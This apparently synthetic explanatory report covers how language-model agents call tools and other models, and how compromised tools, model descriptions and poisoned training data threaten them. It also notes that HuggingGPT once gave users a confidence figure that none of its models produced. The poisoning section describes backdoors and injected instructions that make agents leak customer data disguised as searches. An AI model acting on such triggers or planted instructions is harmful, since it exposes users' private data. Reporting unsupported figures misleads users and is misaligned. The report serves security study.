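# Language-Model Agents That Call Tools and Other Models: How They Work and How Compromised Components Threaten Them

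## Tools, agents and the security terms needed here

A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. On its own, it cannot look up today's weather, query a database or send an email, so developers connect it to other software that can. Toolformer (2023) was an early language model that learned when to call a calculator or a search engine. HuggingGPT, from the same year, used one language model to plan a job and assign its parts to other AI models. The assistants and coding agents of 2026 still work this way, but they have many more tools and run for much longer.

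A *tool* is any outside program, service or AI model that a language model can use. A *tool call* is structured text that the model writes for other software to execute. It names a tool and gives the tool's inputs, called arguments. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The *agent framework* is the ordinary software that runs this loop, assembles the model's input and executes its calls.

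### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "Check the temperature in Paris and email it to bob@example.com". The agent has two tools, `get_weather` and `send_email`, both of which appear in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers. Before the model reads the request, the framework places a *tool description* for each tool in the model's input. This is text, usually from the tool's provider, that tells the model what the tool does and what arguments it takes. In simplified form:

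```
get_weather: Returns the current temperature in a city.
  Arguments: location (city and country)
send_email: Sends an email from the user's account.
  Arguments: to (an address), body (the message)
```

The user's request follows. The model reads all of this and writes a tool call:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France"}}
```

Nothing has happened yet, because this is only text. The framework now reads it, finds the function with that name and runs it with that argument. The function returns a *tool result*:

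```
{"location": "Paris, France", "temperature_celsius": 15}
```

The framework adds the call and the result to the end of the input and runs the model again on the whole of it. With the temperature now in front of it, the model writes:

```
{"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"to": "bob@example.com",
 "body": "It is 15°C in Paris."}}
```

The framework sends the email, adds the result `{"status": "sent"}` to the input and runs the model a third time. The model then writes an ordinary sentence telling the user that it is 15°C in Paris and that Bob has the email. The loop ends because this sentence contains no tool call. Current models can write several calls at once, but here the model must write them one after the other because the body of the email depends on the result of the weather lookup.

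Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Usually the developer's code runs the tools. Anthropic's servers run a few of them, including web search, and may complete several searches before the developer's code receives anything. In both cases, every action an agent takes passes through conventional software that could in principle refuse it, and many defences rely on this.

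The form of a call is easy to check. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes each call fit the format in the tool's definition, which rules out an email with no address. Strict mode doesn't catch a wrong address, because a call that mails the user's files to a stranger has exactly the same form as the call that mails Bob.

A tool consists of executable code and a description, and the model receives only the description (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *TRUSTDESC*). For example, the sample `send_email` function in OpenAI's guide is a stand-in that prints its inputs and returns "sent" without sending anything. In the guide's sample answer, the model then tells the user that the email has gone to Bob. This is harmless in a tutorial, but a model in a working system could not tell from that word alone whether an email had been sent either.

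### One sequence of tokens

The trace above separates descriptions, request, calls and results to make them easier to read, but the model receives them as one continuous text. According to OpenAI, its servers insert the tool definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the top of the input, and bill them as input. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template Anthropic uses for the same purpose. The template starts with a sentence announcing the tools and some instructions on format, followed by the tool definitions and then the developer's instructions. Text from a tool's provider therefore appears directly above the developer's instructions, in the same block.

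Software then converts everything into *tokens*, short pieces of text, often parts of words, which the model handles as numbers. In OpenAI's published code for its gpt-oss models, a single function turns an entire conversation about the weather, including the tool call and its result, into one list of tokens. Special markers in the list show where each message starts and what kind of source it came from.

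Models learn in training to treat the marked parts differently, but this learned behavior is less reliable than an enforced barrier. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, contrasts agents with traditional programs, in which the programming language and access controls regulate where data can go. In an agent, anything in the input can affect anything in the output. The weather service in the example supplies a temperature, but any text it returns will be in the model's input when the model decides whom to email and what to write.

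### The Model Context Protocol

Tools once needed a custom connector for every application that used them, so 20 applications and 50 tools could require 1,000 connectors. If the applications and tools all follow one standard, each needs only one adapter, 70 in total. Anthropic introduced such a standard, the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring.

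Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in MCP. The *host* is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude Code, and it contains the agent framework defined above. An *MCP server* is a program that provides tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. *Clients* are connectors inside the host, each of which connects to exactly one server.

Two messages do most of the work, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives their exact form. A client sends `tools/list`, and the server replies with the name, description and input format of each tool it offers. When the model writes a call, the client passes it on almost unchanged:

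```
{"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France"}}}
```

The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host adds to the model's input. A server can also change its list of tools later and notify the client of the change. Tool names are unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and the host has to distinguish between them.

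Under the Model Context Protocol's design, a server should not see the whole conversation or the other servers. This protects confidentiality between servers, but the host still gathers text from all of them for the model, and the protocol lets each application decide how to manage that text. A server that cannot read another server's messages can still supply a description or a result that appears beside them in the model's input.

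The Model Context Protocol's security rules use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A human *should* always be able to deny a tool call, and the client *should* show the user a call's inputs before sending them. Servers *must* sanitize their outputs, but an attacker who runs a server has no reason to comply, and the client can't tell from the message format whether a server is honest.

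Anthropic gave MCP away in December 2025. Its new home is the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block as a fund within the Linux Foundation. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects. MCP's existing maintainers still set its technical direction, according to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which also reported over 97 million downloads a month of the software kits for building MCP programs. By July 2026 the figure was close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These counts include automated downloads, so they are a better measure of how much software depends on MCP than of how many people use it.

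The revision of 28 July 2026 is the largest since the launch. Most of the nine major changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) help make the protocol *stateless*. Previously, a client and a server began with a handshake and could then share a session, which tied the client to one running copy of the server. Now every request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy can answer. If a tool needs something from the user during a call, such as a confirmation, the server returns an unfinished result and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. The maintainers also tightened the rules on login credentials, let clients store tool lists for a stated time, and began to retire some features with at least twelve months' notice. One of these is sampling, which let a server request text from the client's model.

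One change to MCP puts sensitive identifiers in the model's input. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns a *handle*, a short identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model copies into later calls. In the commentary *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), an engineer who builds such systems, warns that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation could steal or plant a handle. MCP's guidance is for the server to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use the handle, which makes a stolen handle useless to a thief. A server without any login cannot make that check, so anyone who holds the handle can use it. For that case, the guidance is to use a long random handle that expires.

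### Security terms

Security engineers traditionally pursue three goals, which Kim and colleagues adapt to agents. *Confidentiality* means that only people and programs with permission can read information, including passwords, the user's private data and whatever the agent has stored from earlier sessions. In the Paris example, the email to Bob would breach confidentiality if it included a passage from the user's private correspondence. *Availability* means that the system stays usable and does not use up its owner's resources. A tool undermines availability if its results make the agent call it repeatedly, with a charge for each call.

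A system has *integrity* when no unauthorized party has altered its data, decisions or actions. An attacker violates integrity by changing 15 to 35 in the weather result. Planting text that leads the model to replace Bob's address with a stranger's also violates it, even if all the data stays correct. Kim and colleagues also count a model's own mistakes as integrity problems. The narrower definition separates attacks from accidents, such as a broken thermometer that reports 35 degrees and produces the same false email without any breach. The agent usually cannot tell whether an attack or an accident has happened.

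A *trust boundary* is a line where data or instructions pass from one party's control to another's, so the receiver has reason to check them. In the example, the tool descriptions and the weather result both cross a trust boundary on their way from the provider into the model's input. Ye and colleagues single out the descriptions because current designs assume they are honest and match the code.

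A *compromised component* is a tool, model, package or server in the chain whose behaviour an attacker controls fully or partly. For example, a weather tool is compromised if an attacker has made it return the wrong temperature for just one city, and ordinary testing might never reveal it.

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or of test cases in which the attacker reached the goal. The same attack can have very different rates depending on which of the two is counted. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5% and 20 attempts on each test case, the rate is 5% per attempt and about 64% per test case. The definition of success also matters, because a harmful call does less damage if the model only writes it than if the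 framework executes it.

### Where the attacker stands

Kim and colleagues sort attackers into three positions by the access they have when the attack runs. An *external* attacker cannot interact with the agent but can change what it will read, such as a web page, a document or a software package. They also count attacks through malicious tools as external, whether the harm lies in the tool's code or in instructions hidden in its description. A *user-level* attacker can put text directly into the agent's input, either by typing the request or by slipping text into a request that someone else makes in good faith. An *internal* attacker has access to parts of the agent and can plant a backdoor in the model (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) or tamper with the agent's stored memory.

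The survey describes the external position as the most constrained but highly realistic, and the internal one as the most dangerous but less practical. Calling the internal position less practical seems too reassuring for models that people download. Someone who publishes a backdoored model file needs no access to the victim's system when the backdoor activates, because the victim has already installed the model, much as a user installs a malicious tool. Yet the survey classes the poisoned tool as an external attack and the poisoned model as an internal one, so the label alone is a poor guide to how hard an attack is to carry out.

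## Toolformer: training a model to decide when to call a tool

A language model trained only to continue text does not write tool calls on its own. Before 2023, developers either paid people to write large numbers of examples or put examples for one task into the model's prompt. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a more general method that needed only a handful of examples per tool and let the model choose when to call each one.

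They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a large collection of web text. GPT-J itself added tool calls to the text. The researchers discarded the calls that did not help it predict what came next, then trained GPT-J further on the rest, a step known as *fine-tuning*. The finished model writes its calls in the middle of ordinary sentences, as in this example from the paper:

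```
Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%) passed the test.
```

The brackets hold the call, an arrow and the result.

### Building the training data

To get candidate calls, the researchers prompted GPT-J with a few example sentences that already contained calls, followed by a new text to annotate. They computed the probability that GPT-J would start a call at each position in the new text. By default, they kept up to five positions per text where this probability was at least 5% and had the model generate up to five calls at each, so one text could produce up to 25 candidates for a single tool. Software then executed all the calls and recorded the results.

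Many candidates were useless, so the next step was a filter. It relies on the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of text: the less probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. For a call at position *i*, the researchers measured the loss on the tokens from *i* onwards, with some extra text *z* placed in front of the passage:

```
L(z) = − Σ w_t · log p(x_{i+t} | z, x_1, …, x_{i+t−1}),   t = 0, 1, 2, …
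```

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to each actual token *x*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The weights fall in equal steps from 1/3 for the next token to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero after that, so a call counts as useful only if its result helps the model predict those five tokens.

The filter compares two losses:

```
L⁺ = L(the call with its result)
L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(the call without its result)

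Keep the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ
```

The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools. In the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall", a candidate call just before "330" might ask a question-answering tool for the tower's height. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on the rest of the sentence is 2.9 with no call, 2.7 with the call but no result, and 1.4 with the call and the result "330 metres". Then L⁻ is 2.7 and L⁺ is 1.4. The difference is 1.3, which is above the threshold, so the call stays. With natural logarithms, a drop of 1.3 means the model gives the following tokens about 3.7 times as much probability, on a weighted geometric average.

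The comparison includes the call without its result because the question alone can be a hint. If the question alone had reduced the loss to 1.9, the call with its result would still have improved on no call by 1.5, but the answer would have contributed only 0.5 of that, so the filter would have dropped the call.

The researchers put the surviving calls and their results back into the original texts and fine-tuned GPT-J on them with standard next-token prediction. Training on the calls did not damage the model's general ability. With calls switched off, Toolformer predicted unseen text as well as a copy of GPT-J trained on the same web pages without calls.

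When the trained model writes the arrow, software pauses it, runs the call, inserts the result into the text and lets the model continue. This is an early form of the loop in the Paris example.

### Five tools and their effect

| Tool | What it was | Training examples that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Atlas, a language model that retrieves documents before it answers | 18,526 |
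| Wikipedia search | A keyword search engine that returns short passages | 60,974 |
| Calculator | A short program for the four basic operations | 3,680 |
| Calendar | A function that returns the current date | 20,587 |
| Translation | NLLB, a 600-million-parameter model that translates into English | 3,156 |

Two of these tools, Atlas and the translator, are neural networks built on language models. The calculator and translator figures are based on a threshold of 0.5, which is lower than the one used for the other tools. Even with this lower threshold, more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

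One of the main tests was LAMA, in which a model completes short factual statements that lack, for instance, a date or a place. The scores are percentages of correct completions on its three parts:

| Model | SQuAD | Google-RE | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 33.8 | 11.5 | 53.5 |
| Toolformer with calls switched off | 22.1 | 6.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-3, about 25 times larger | 26.8 | 7.0 | 39.8 |

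Toolformer beat the best baseline of the same size, which was Toolformer with its calls switched off, by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points. Toolformer called its question-answering tool, the model Atlas, in 98.1% of cases. Most of the improvement therefore comes from Atlas, and the correct facts Toolformer gave users were usually Atlas's answers.

The 98.1% call rate also depends heavily on a decoding setting. The researchers had the model open a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens. When they required it to be the single most likely token, the share of T-REx statements with a call fell to 40.3%, and the score fell from 53.5 to 47.8. Under this stricter rule, the model got 44.3% right on the statements where it made no call, against 34.9% across all statements with calls switched off, so it tended to skip the calls it needed least, a selectivity it lost under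 the looser rule.

### A check in training and none in use

The filter was designed to find useful calls, but it also gives the integrity of the training data some protection, because it tests each result against the text that someone has already written after the call. If the question-answering tool had returned "150 metres" for the Eiffel Tower, the loss on the real sentence would probably have gone up. If it had risen to 3.2, another invented number, L⁻ − L⁺ would be −0.5, and the filter would discard the call. The filter would remove most calls to a tool that always returned false answers.

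However, the filter checks whether a tool's result improves the model's predictions, which is only a rough proxy for whether the result is true. If a web page gives the wrong height, the filter favours a tool that returns the same wrong height. An irrelevant result can also score well. In one example from the paper, a search for "Fast train success" returned an unrelated passage about a 1971 pop single, which still lowered the loss by 0.92, just short of the usual threshold.

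Filtering could also make the model trust a tool more than it should. The filter removes calls without recording which tools they came from. If a tool gives a false answer one time in ten, the filter discards most of the false answers and keeps the accurate ones, so the tool appears almost always right in the fine-tuning data. Schick and colleagues suggest that the noise left after filtering is useful because it discourages the model from following every result blindly, but they report no measurement of how well Toolformer resists false results.

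Even this check is absent when the model is in use, because the model has not yet written the text that would be compared with the tool's result. Software inserts whatever the tool returns and the model continues from there, so a tool that was accurate throughout training could return false results a month later without any check.

Two of Toolformer's tools changed harmlessly between training and use. The researchers built the training data with a small version of Atlas, which could handle millions of calls, and switched to a much larger version for the finished model. For the calendar, they took the dates in the training data from each page's web address. Both choices were sensible, but nothing in the method would have prevented a worse replacement.

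Some later work added checks on each call at the time of use. In *TOOLVERIFIER* (Mekala, Weston and colleagues, 2024), the model picks its two best candidate tools, writes a question that distinguishes them, answers it and then chooses. It checks each argument in much the same way. Across four sets of tasks, these checks raised the share of fully correct calls from 81.4% to 89.5%. They help against a badly chosen tool or a wrong argument, but they finish before the tool returns anything, so they can't check its output.

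Two limits in Toolformer reduced the damage a false tool result could do. First, the model was allowed at most one call per input, to stop it from calling tools endlessly, and its training data contained no chains of calls. A false result could spoil the text after it, but it could not become the argument of another call. Second, none of the five tools could send or delete anything. The agent in the Paris example has neither limit, so it puts a false temperature directly into an email.

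### How models learn to use tools now

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, to supervised learning from examples and then to reinforcement learning. It places Toolformer in the supervised period. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Developers now commonly train models on examples first and then with rewards.

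The examples are *traces*, complete records of a task, including the tool calls, their results and the final answer. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) used 30,395 traces. Its training loss covers only the tokens the model has to write. Tool results stay in the input as context, so the model learns to act on them but not to generate them.

Developers still need a way to filter out bad traces, and many do it by checking the final answer. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, kept traces from a Llama 3 model when the answer was correct. In one version of the training, they also required that the same model had answered the question incorrectly without tools, which is similar to comparing L⁺ with L⁻. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on questions about obscure subjects, but results elsewhere were mixed.

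*MUA-RL* (2025) follows a short supervised phase with reinforcement learning on conversations of several turns. In its supervised data, some tool results come from real MCP servers and others from a language model that simulates the tool. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains a specialist agent model with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, and trains one general model to imitate this and other specialists. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, takes a similar approach, with tool use as one of five specialisms. Each specialist works in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine, a verifier scores the outcome, and the developers merge the specialists' weights into one model.

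*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports training on a larger scale, with 1,107 different tools across all tasks and about 62 available in an average task. Each task uses a written rubric, a rule-based program or a comparison with the expected final state to decide whether the model succeeded.

So training now checks the outcome of a whole task rather than the next five tokens, which suits long tasks much better. The model can still lose its reward if a tool returns false results during training and they make the task fail. The verifier is usually gone once training ends, just as Toolformer's filter was. Scoring by outcome also lets an agent earn the full reward for finishing its task even if it makes a harmful extra call along the way. Toolformer's filter mostly prevented this by requiring each call to be useful in its own right.

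### Poisoned tool-use data

Researchers have studied how an attacker could exploit that gap. *Poisoning* means planting examples in training data to change what a model learns, often to give it a backdoor. Attackers could plant examples in open-source collections, which supplied some of the traces used in *Beam Model Technical Report*. They could also infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out. Outsiders can rarely inspect the data. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), several leading developers rely mainly on synthetic data for this kind of reinforcement learning and do not release it.

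Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Malice in Agentland*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 traces of simulated retail customer service and measured the share of test tasks in which it sent private data to the attacker's server. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces, worked in 1% of tasks with 80, and worked in 97% with 100, which was 2.5% of the data.

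An attacker might not need access to the training data. In another experiment, the researchers had a stronger model produce the traces while one of its tools, disguised as a compliance log, returned hidden instructions to leak customer details. The stronger model leaked details in 200 of its roughly 4,000 traces. Fine-tuning on these traces raised the share of tasks in which the smaller model followed the same instructions from 17% to 100%. Its success at the legitimate work also rose, from 23% to 44%, so a developer who measured only task success would have seen an improvement and missed the leaks.

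Neither screening the data nor further training worked well as a defense. In this customer-service data, the screening model that caught the most poisoned traces found only 21% of them and also flagged half of the clean data. That would leave 158 poisoned traces, more than the 100 that had been enough in the first experiment. Boisvert and colleagues also trained a poisoned model with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing each one. Task success rose by about ten points, but attack success stayed above 99%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the training never discouraged the behavior it set off.

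Other attackers could poison a model themselves and publish it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) trained models to respond to combinations of ordinary words from a field such as medicine or video streaming. When the words appear, the agent reads the user's stored details and sends them out disguised as a search request. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) did something similar to coding agents, with a trigger that arrives in a tool result. The attack produced correctly formatted calls and succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

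Poison can enter even earlier, in the web text used to pretrain a model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put poisoned documents into 0.1% of that text, then trained the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The documents described the trigger and the attacker's command as if they were routine technical facts. When the user's request contained a file path of the targeted kind, the largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. By the formula in the previous section, a rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure.

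The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 92.7% for the file-path trigger. But the largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the attack planted one fixed command. The study did not test whether the trend continues in far larger models or extends to harmful actions that adapt to the system they run on.

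## HuggingGPT: one model that plans the work and assigns it to others

Toolformer made at most one call per input and could use only the five tools in its training data. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) removed both limits without training a model. It used ChatGPT as a *controller*, a language model that plans a task and assigns its parts to other models or tools. The other models came from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models for others to download. Many do a single job that ChatGPT could not do at the time, such as finding the objects in a photo or reading text aloud.

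The system copies each candidate model's description from Hugging Face into the controller's prompt, and the controller uses these descriptions to choose a model. Connecting a new model requires only a description, with no retraining. Shen and colleagues consider this openness a strength because the system can use new models as the community publishes them, but it also lets text written by strangers influence which models run.

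### One request, six tasks

In the paper's main example, a user asks HuggingGPT to detect the pose of a person in a picture, generate a new picture of someone in that pose from a written description, and describe the result aloud. HuggingGPT handles the request in four stages.

The first stage is *task planning*. The controller's prompt contains the user's request, the 24 types of task it may use, the required format and a few worked examples. In this case the controller produced six tasks. With invented file names and wording, such a plan looks like this:

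```
[{"task": "pose-detection", "id": 0, "dep": [-1],
  "args": {"image": "dancer.jpg"}},
 {"task": "pose-text-to-image", "id": 1, "dep": [0],
  "args": {"text": "a robot on a beach", "image": "<resource>-0"}},
 {"task": "object-detection", "id": 2, "dep": [1],
  "args": {"image": "<resource>-1"}},
 {"task": "image-cls", "id": 3, "dep": [1],
  "args": {"image": "<resource>-1"}},
 {"task": "image-to-text", "id": 4, "dep": [1],
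  "args": {"image": "<resource>-1"}},
 {"task": "text-to-speech", "id": 5, "dep": [4],
  "args": {"text": "<resource>-4"}}]
```

The `task` field gives the task's type, and `id` gives its number. The `dep` field lists the tasks that must finish first, with −1 for none. The `args` field holds the inputs, where `<resource>-0` stands for whatever task 0 produces. Here `image-cls` sorts the picture into a category, and `image-to-text` writes a caption.

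In *model selection*, the controller picks a Hugging Face model for each task. Ordinary software then handles *task execution*. It runs the pose detector, replaces `<resource>-0` with the resulting file and starts the image generator. Once the new picture exists, tasks 2, 3 and 4 can run at the same time. When the caption is ready, the software substitutes it for `<resource>-4` and the speech model reads it aloud. The paper describes no step in which the controller checks the caption first.

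The last stage is *response generation*. The controller receives the request, the plan, the names of the chosen models and all their outputs, and writes an answer for the user. The answer usually lists the models and includes the locations of any files they made.

HuggingGPT writes its whole plan before any model runs, whereas other agents of the time, such as AutoGPT, planned one step at a time. Shen and colleagues saw drawbacks in both approaches. Step-by-step planning needs many more queries and can fall into an endless loop, while a plan made in advance may contain errors that nothing corrects. They did not discuss how the choice affects security. In HuggingGPT, a false caption can change what the speech model reads out, but it cannot add a seventh task to the existing plan. The agent in the Paris example has no such protection, because the model reads each result before it writes the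 next call. HuggingGPT's protection lasts for only one request, because the prompt for the next plan includes the conversation log, which may contain earlier outputs.

### How the controller chooses a model

Hugging Face has too many models for all their descriptions to fit in a prompt, so the system makes a shortlist first:

```
S = all models whose task type matches the task
C = the K models in S with the most downloads
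Choice = the controller's pick from C, after reading the request,
         the task and the description of each model in C
```

The controller returns the name of one model and a reason for choosing it. Shen and colleagues rank the models by downloads because, they suggest in a footnote, downloads reflect a model's popularity and quality to some extent.

Suppose K is 3 and four captioning models have 900,000, 400,000, 250,000 and 3,000 downloads. The fourth might be the most accurate, but the controller won't receive its description. The same rule keeps out a newly published malicious model, unless someone has inflated its download count.

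Popularity may also affect the final choice. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks how many objects are in a photo of an airport. HuggingGPT's answer includes reasons for its choice of models. One reason for the object detector is that it had the most downloads, and one for the captioning model is how often people use it. If these are the real reasons, popularity influenced the final choice as well as the shortlist. The controller never tests candidates on a sample input, so its only evidence of quality is the download count and the publisher's own text.

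### How well it worked

Three human experts judged HuggingGPT on 130 requests, with different language models as the controller. They recorded whether each plan could run, whether it made sense for the request and whether the final result satisfied the user's request:

| Judgement | Alpaca-13b | Vicuna-13b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan could run | 51.04% | 79.41% | 91.22% |
| Plan made sense | 32.17% | 58.41% | 78.47% |
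| Request resolved | 6.92% | 15.64% | 63.08% |

For GPT-3.5, the experts also judged 84.29% of the model selections sensible. If mistakes in planning and selection were independent, about 66% of requests would pass both stages (0.7847 × 0.8429), only slightly more than the 63.08% that succeeded. Most failures therefore probably began with the controller's decisions rather than with the models that carried them out. About one plan in eight ran without trouble but did not suit the request (the gap between the first two rows), and software that checks only for errors would miss these plans.

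GPT-4 planned better than GPT-3.5 but was still unreliable. On 46 complex requests for which human experts had written the correct plans, GPT-4 got 41.36% right when the tasks formed a simple sequence and 58.33% when they branched, as in the six-task example. GPT-3.5 scored 18.18% and 20.83%. Each score is based on so few requests that a single one shifts it by more than four percentage points. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers for a larger test of 3,497 requests, so many of the answers to the harder requests were probably wrong. In *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues later built a benchmark for this kind of planning, which had lacked a standard one.

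These scores come from models that are now long out of date. The planning tests also compared only the types of task and ignored the arguments. In one conversation from the HuggingGPT paper, the user has a photo turned into an outline drawing and then asks for a new image based on the drawing. The plan printed for the second request uses the original photo instead, and a test that ignores arguments would mark it correct.

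### What each stage takes on trust

All of these tests used honest components. The next table lists what HuggingGPT accepts without checking and who could change it.

| Stage | What it takes on trust | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | The request and the log of earlier exchanges | Anyone whose text the user pastes in, or the provider of a model whose output is in the log |
| Model selection | Each model's task type and description | The model's publisher |
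| Model selection | The download count | Anyone able to download a model many times |
| Task execution | That the model behaves as its description claims | The publisher, or whoever runs the computer that hosts it |
| Task execution | The output of one model, as input to the next | The publisher or host of the earlier model |
| Response generation | All the outputs together | The publisher or host of any model in the plan |

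The user then takes the final answer on trust, although any party in the table might have affected it.

One publisher can control several of these inputs at once. Whoever uploads a captioning model usually also writes the description that HuggingGPT uses when choosing a model, and determines what the captioning model returns.

Where a model runs determines who else the operator has to trust. HuggingGPT used copies on the operator's own machine when it could, which were faster, and Hugging Face's cloud service for the rest. With a local copy, the cloud host can't alter the output, but the operator has to load a stranger's file, which may contain malicious code.

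An answer can also mislead even when no component is compromised. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked what animal was in a picture and what it was doing. The image classifier gave "tiger" a score of 88.6%. The question-answering model ranked "sitting" first with 82.9% and "laying down" second with 73.9%, and the captioning model described a zebra lying on a rock. HuggingGPT told the user that the animal was a tiger and that it was "laying down" with 77.8% confidence, a figure that appears in none of the models' outputs. The answer also left out the zebra and the higher score for "sitting".

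The picture may well have shown a tiger lying down, in which case the controller combined the outputs sensibly. But a user who read only the answer would not have known that the models disagreed, and disagreement is one of the few visible signs that a component has gone wrong.

Shen and colleagues list four limitations of HuggingGPT. The quality of its plans depends on its controller, the repeated calls to the controller take time, and model descriptions take up limited space in the prompt. The fourth, which they call instability, is that a language model sometimes ignores instructions or gives wrong answers, which can break the workflow. None of the four concerns an attack. That is understandable in a research prototype meant to show that the approach could work, but later products kept much of the design and connected it to private data and real accounts.

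### Controllers that direct other agents

The closest successor is a controller whose workers are themselves agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in the Research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the research and writes instructions for several *subagents*, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent reads the findings, starts more subagents if needed and then writes the report. A separate agent adds the citations.

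With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher on Anthropic's internal research test than Opus 4 working alone. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. Anthropic attributes the higher score mainly to the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Dividing the work therefore helps largely because it lets the system use more tokens than one agent's input can hold.

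The lead agent can change its plan after reading what the subagents found, so it lacks the protection of HuggingGPT's fixed plan. A false finding can affect later searches as well as the report's conclusions. The lead agent also bases its decisions on the subagents' summaries rather than the full web pages, and a summary can omit the context that would have exposed an error or a planted claim.

Human testers noticed that early versions of Anthropic's agents consistently chose pages optimized for search engines over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. Relying on search rankings had much the same effect as HuggingGPT's reliance on download counts, because both used popularity as a substitute for quality. Anthropic added advice on judging sources to the agents' prompts, which helped.

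Anthropic built an agent that checks descriptions against behaviour, which HuggingGPT never attempted. The agent tries a flawed MCP tool dozens of times, then rewrites the tool's description to prevent the failures it encountered. Agents that used the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time. The method is good at finding unintentional mistakes but, like Toolformer's filter, it cannot catch a tool that changes later.

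### Model routers

A *model router* performs only the selection stage, sending each message to one of several models without dividing the work. At its launch in August 2025, GPT-5 in ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router selects a model based on the conversation's type and difficulty, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models by hand.

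The launch went badly, and Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and Go plan subscribers to its reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. By the autumn of 2026, most paying users chose the model and the amount of thinking themselves, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Some automatic choices remain, such as a setting for business customers that adds thinking time when a question seems to need it. One model also still calls another in ChatGPT Voice, which since September 2026 has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, according to OpenAI's release notes.

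Hugging Face built its own router in October 2025, HuggingChat Omni, which chooses from more than 100 open models, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face launches Omni Chat, an AI router for open source models*. In the launch post *HuggingChat Omni*, victor, a member of Hugging Face's chat team, explains that the operator defines a set of routes, such as translation or code generation, and gives each one a description, a main model and some substitutes. A small language model reads the conversation and picks the route.

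This closes a gap in HuggingGPT's selection rule. The operator decides in advance which model handles translation, so a publisher cannot get its model chosen through a flattering description or a high download count. OpenAI's router goes further and chooses only among OpenAI's own models. Omni still depends on models from outside publishers, and if one of its chosen models were compromised, the router would keep sending it work. Omni does at least show users which model is answering.

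### Tool search and direct transfer of results

HuggingGPT shortlists models because their descriptions take up space in the prompt, and agents with many MCP servers have the same problem. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with five servers and 58 tools, whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation begins. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* also reports that Claude becomes significantly less accurate at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

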